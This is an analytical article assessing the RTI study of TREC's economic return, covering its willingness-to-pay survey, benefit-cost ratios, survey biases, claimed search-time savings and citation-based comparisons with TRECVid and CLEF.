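| 0% | $2.0 million | $0.2 million |
| 1% | $2.1 million | $0.3 million |
| 10% | $3.5 million | $1.7 million |
| 25% | $5.7 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% (first bid) | $9.3 million | $7.5 million |
| 70% | $12.2 million | $10.4 million |
| 100% | $16.6 million | $14.8 million |
| 200% | $31.3 million | $29.5 million |
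| 1,000% | $148.3 million | $146.5 million |

Respondents who reached either end of the scale without settling on a value could name their own. If several people from one organisation answered, the team used the answer of the most senior or best-informed person, or an average if it couldn't tell whose answer was most representative.

### Costs, benefits and discounting

The study gives all amounts in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2 million of TREC's costs, DARPA $5.9 million, and other government bodies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, $10.1 million. Universities and other organisations outside government paid the remaining $1.9 million. American participants spent another $0.97 million on travel and registration for the workshops.

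| | Reported by respondents | Extrapolated to the whole country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | $105.1 million | $153.0 million |
| Costs, including attendance | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Net benefit | $75.1 million | $123.0 million |
| Benefits, discounted to 1991 | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs, discounted to 1991 | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 3.35 | 5.07 |

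Discounting gives less weight to money that arrives later, because money available earlier can be invested. Rowe and colleagues used a rate of 7% a year, as the US government's budget office recommends. The value in 1991 of an amount B that arrives t years later is

B / 1.07ᵗ.

A million dollars of benefits in 2009 therefore counts as 1,000,000 / 1.07¹⁸ ≈ $296,000, the sum that would have grown to a million by 2009 at 7% a year. The benefit-cost ratio divides the discounted benefits by the discounted costs. Discounting halves both totals but lowers the ratio only from 3.50 to 3.35, because TREC's costs and benefits were spread similarly over the years.

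The study also reports an internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which the benefits would equal the costs. It is 128% for the reported benefits and 250% for the extrapolated ones. These figures mostly reflect TREC's first few years. At a rate of 128%, each year counts for less than half as much as the year before, so costs and benefits after the mid-1990s have little effect on the result.

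The team extrapolated by assuming that organisations that did not answer had gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that did. The companies that answered accounted for 58% of the estimated spending on search research by American companies. The universities that answered accounted for 47% of computer science research spending at the universities considered. Extrapolation raises the estimated benefits by 39% for companies and 83% for universities.

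The cost figures contain two oddities. The report's text gives total investment as $41.7 million, but the contributions listed below it add up to $29.0 million, the total in the table. The higher figure is probably a mistake. Even if it were right, the ratio before discounting would be about 2.5. The table also shows costs of only $61,000 for 1997, when 51 teams took part, compared with $2.1 million the year before and $1.7 million the year after. Some of that year's funding may be missing or recorded under another year. Adding $1.9 million for 1997 would reduce the discounted ratio from 3.35 to about 3.1.

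### What respondents valued most

Respondents also rated each of TREC's products for their own research:

| | Users | Very important | Somewhat important | Not very important |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test collections | 91 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Evaluation methods | 89 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Research papers | 91 | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Workshops | 77 | 55% | 39% | 6% |

The three most highly rated products are available to researchers who never take part. This suggests that much of TREC's value comes from what remains available after each campaign, though the team did not divide the dollar estimate among the four products.

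The TREC study did not divide its estimate among the tracks, and ratings of the tracks differ widely. Of the 61 people who had used the original search track, 77% called it very important, compared with 16% of the 25 who had used the spam track. The benefit-cost ratio is an average over all the tracks, so some of them may have cost more than they were worth. For the same reason, the ratio doesn't show whether adding another track would be worth the cost.

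Some benefits have no dollar value in the study. Among the academics, 84% believed that taking part in TREC workshops improved their graduate students' job prospects, and 67% thought TREC had led more people to take advanced degrees.

### Who answered, and why it matters

People chose whether to answer the survey. According to the survey plan that NIST prepared for government approval, RTI intended to advertise the survey on a mailing list of about 500 former TREC participants and in a newsletter sent to about 1,700 members of the wider retrieval community. RTI expected around 5% of the people it reached to give usable answers, and offered the chance to win a $400 music player. Of the 93 American respondents, 77 had attended a TREC workshop. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was somewhat biased.

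This bias is a serious problem for the ratio of 5.07, which is based on the assumption that people who ignored the survey gained as much as those who answered it. It matters less for the ratio of 3.35, which includes only the benefits respondents reported and counts everyone else's as zero.

Even the lower ratio is too high if respondents exaggerated, and they had some reason to. The invitation said the most important reason to take part was to help TREC with future planning. Anyone who wanted TREC to continue could give a high figure without having to pay it.

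### The effect of the first bid

People who are unsure of a value tend to stay close to the first number they hear. Economists call this starting-point bias, and Rowe and colleagues mention it in a footnote. They could have avoided it by asking each respondent about a single amount and estimating the average value from the yes and no answers, but that would have required a larger sample than they could be sure of getting.

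The first bid was also high, at half the cost of the organisation's search researchers for every year it had used TREC. Because the bid rose with staff numbers, a firm with a hundred researchers would start at about $73 million and a firm with ten at $7.5 million, even if both had used the same collection for the same purpose. A larger group may well gain more from TREC, but respondents saw a bid based on that assumption before they had given any answer.

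Survey respondents also estimated what TREC-like services would be worth over the following year. Their answers added up to $5.2 million, compared with reported benefits of $6.4 million for 2009. The similarity of the two figures is only weakly reassuring, because both questions used the same kind of bidding and a high first bid would have raised both.

### A few companies account for most of the total

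Companies account for $90.2 million of the reported benefits, or 86%. The appendix shows that this figure is based on few answers. Thirteen people at American companies that sell search services or software valued TREC at an average of $6.54 million, or $85 million altogether. The highest answer was $27.6 million. If the total includes that answer in full, leaving it out would cut the net benefit from $75 million to about $47 million.

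In follow-up interviews, people at companies typically said they had estimated what it would have cost to reach the same quality on the same schedule without TREC. This can overstate the benefit. Suppose a company would have had to spend $5 million on its own test collection, but the resulting improvement in search was worth only $2 million in profit. Without TREC, the company would not have built the collection and would have forgone the $2 million, so TREC was worth $2 million to it. Many companies said they would have spent whatever was necessary. Some of them might have, but this is easy to say when they never had to pay.

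Academics mostly estimated how much time they would have wasted without TREC, for example on poor data. These estimates are closer to a real loss, because academics had fixed budgets and could not have bought a replacement for TREC.

The total may also be too low. The study counts the costs of the whole programme but only the benefits to American organisations. Another 132 answers from outside the United States averaged $0.29 million, or roughly $38 million in total, though some respondents may have worked for the same organisation. The study also stops in 2009, and researchers have continued to use the old collections since then.

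### Adding the participants' work

The study's cost estimate includes participants' travel and registration but not their labour. Rowe and colleagues give two reasons. Some respondents had probably already subtracted their own effort when they estimated the value of TREC, so including it as a cost would count it twice. And nobody could say how much of the work was an extra cost of TREC, since the teams would have spent much of that time on research anyway.

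Both reasons are sensible, but they don't justify a figure of zero. One way to test the result is to ask how much extra labour would wipe out the net benefit. At the study's own rate of $146,326 a year, the answer is

75,068,000 / 146,326 ≈ 513 person-years.

The yearly numbers of participating teams from 1992 to 2008 add up to 1,156, so the net benefit would disappear if each team had spent about 5.3 months a year on work it would not otherwise have done. That is far more than the one month assumed earlier for a typical entry, though many TREC teams entered several tracks. If only American teams are counted, because only American benefits are, the figure rises to about eleven months per entry, since the attendance costs imply roughly 550 American entries.

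The margin is much smaller if respondents also exaggerated:

| True benefits as a share of those reported | Net benefit without labour | Extra labour that would erase it | Per participating team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $75.1 million | 513 person-years | 5.3 months |
| Three quarters | $48.8 million | 333 person-years | 3.5 months |
| Half | $22.5 million | 154 person-years | 1.6 months |
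| One third | $5.0 million | 34 person-years | 0.4 months |

If each entry took one extra month, TREC would still have returned more than it cost with half the reported benefits, but not with a third. This method could overstate the benefits threefold, but the overstatement would have to outweigh the benefits that the study leaves out, which are those to foreign users, to students and in later years. TREC therefore probably paid for itself, though the survey can't show whether it returned two dollars or five for each dollar spent.

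### Three billion hours of search

Rowe and colleagues asked respondents how much faster people could find something on the web with a search engine from 2009 than with one from 1999, on the same computer and the same web pages. The average answer was 215% faster, which the researchers interpret as taking about half the time. On average, respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. These figures are not part of the study's total.

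American internet users spent about 8.6 billion hours on search between 1999 and 2009. The team calculated that these users would have needed 18.6 billion hours to find the same things if search engines had never improved. It credited TREC with saving up to 3.15 billion of the 9.9 billion extra hours.

The TREC study excludes this figure from its total because both percentages are highly subjective. People would also have searched less if search engines had been poor, and nobody knows what the time they saved was worth to them. At an assumed ten dollars an hour, 3.15 billion hours would be worth $31.5 billion, or 300 times the reported benefits of $105 million, so the study's result would have depended on those two percentages.

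The calculation also seems to overstate the hours. It produces 18.6 billion only if the full ten-year improvement applies to every year, including 1999. But according to the report, the method assumes that the improvement grew steadily over the decade. On that assumption, the same figures give about 7.0 billion extra hours, of which TREC's share would be 2.2 billion.

NIST still used the number to publicise TREC. *Information Retrieval Research Conference Adds Tracks on Health Records, Crowd-sourcing and Micro-blogging* (2011), a NIST news item inviting researchers to take part, mentions savings of up to 3 billion hours, but not that the team had left these savings out of its estimate.

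### Counting citations

Counting citations takes less work than estimating a campaign's economic return, and it does not require guessing what would have happened without the campaign. Researchers list the papers that came out of a campaign and count how often other papers cite them. *The scholarly impact of TRECVid (2003-2009)* (Thornley, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) did this for NIST's video campaign. *Assessing the Scholarly Impact of ImageCLEF* (Tsikrika, Seco de Herrera and Müller) followed with CLEF's image lab, and *The Scholarly Impact of CLEF (2000–2009)* (Tsikrika, Larsen and colleagues, 2013) then covered CLEF as a whole. The RTI study has a similar count for TREC in its appendix.

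| Campaign | Papers included | Number of papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC, 1992–2009 | Proceedings | 1,366 | 16,024 | 11.7 |
| TRECVid, 2003–2009 | Workshop papers and later papers based on the campaign | 2,073 | 15,828 | 7.6 |
| CLEF, 2000–2009 | Proceedings | 873 | 9,137 | 10.5 |
| ImageCLEF, 2003–2009 | Proceedings and organisers' papers about the data | 249 | 2,147 | 8.6 |

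The TREC figures come from Microsoft's academic search engine and the others from Google Scholar. Citation counts depend heavily on the database. For the CLEF proceedings, Tsikrika and colleagues found 9,137 citations in Google Scholar but only 905 in Scopus, a commercial database that covers fewer conference papers and lacked the first two years of the proceedings. Google Scholar covers much more but sometimes merges different papers with similar titles, which can inflate the count.

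The choice of papers matters just as much. The TRECVid list contains 205 workshop papers, which average 11.2 citations each, and 1,868 papers published outside the workshop, which average 7.3. The outside papers lower TRECVid's average but received about 86% of its citations. The CLEF and ImageCLEF studies leave out nearly all papers of this kind because they are hard to find. Researchers who use ImageCLEF's data often give only its web address instead of citing a paper. Tsikrika and colleagues expected a full list to include more than 1,000 articles, about four times as many as they analysed.

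A fairer comparison is between TRECVid's workshop papers and the 179 ImageCLEF papers in the CLEF proceedings, which average 10.8 citations. The two campaigns look about equally influential by this measure. But the TRECVid citations were counted earlier, so the ImageCLEF papers had more time to be cited. This can matter, since citations of the ImageCLEF proceedings rose by 23% between 2011 and 2013.

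Comparisons between TREC and CLEF are similarly unstable. In the table, TREC has slightly more citations per paper. TH Köln's *Scholarly Impact of CLEF and TREC compared*, a proposal for a student thesis, instead gives CLEF a citation rate three times as high as TREC's, and describes this as hard to understand because TREC is older and better known.

Citation counts are more informative within one campaign, because they come from the same database and the papers are in a similar field. Organisers' overview papers made up 11% of the CLEF proceedings but received 30% of the citations, or about 29 each, compared with about eight for each participant's paper. This agrees with the RTI survey, in which more users called TREC's collections and methods very important than its papers or workshops. The most cited quarter of the CLEF papers received 72% of the citations and the least cited quarter 1.5%.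 Most teams' papers, then, had little influence on later work.

Thornley and colleagues also compared teams' scores at TRECVid with their citations and reported a strong relationship. Other researchers may cite the winners because their methods are better, but a high rank also makes a paper easier to notice, and large, well-known groups tend to get both good scores and many citations.

Citation counts can't show whether a campaign was worth its cost, because citations have no price and nobody knows how many the same researchers would have received if they had worked on something else. Citation counts also leave out companies that use a test collection without publishing, and companies reported most of the benefits in the RTI study. Tsikrika and colleagues add that the time researchers save by reusing data is harder to assess than the number of papers they write.

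A high citation count can even include citations from papers that misuse a campaign's results. The papers that tested new methods on TREC's 2004 Robust collection against weak baselines count as signs of TREC's influence if they cite TREC, although their authors ignored the stronger results TREC had published.
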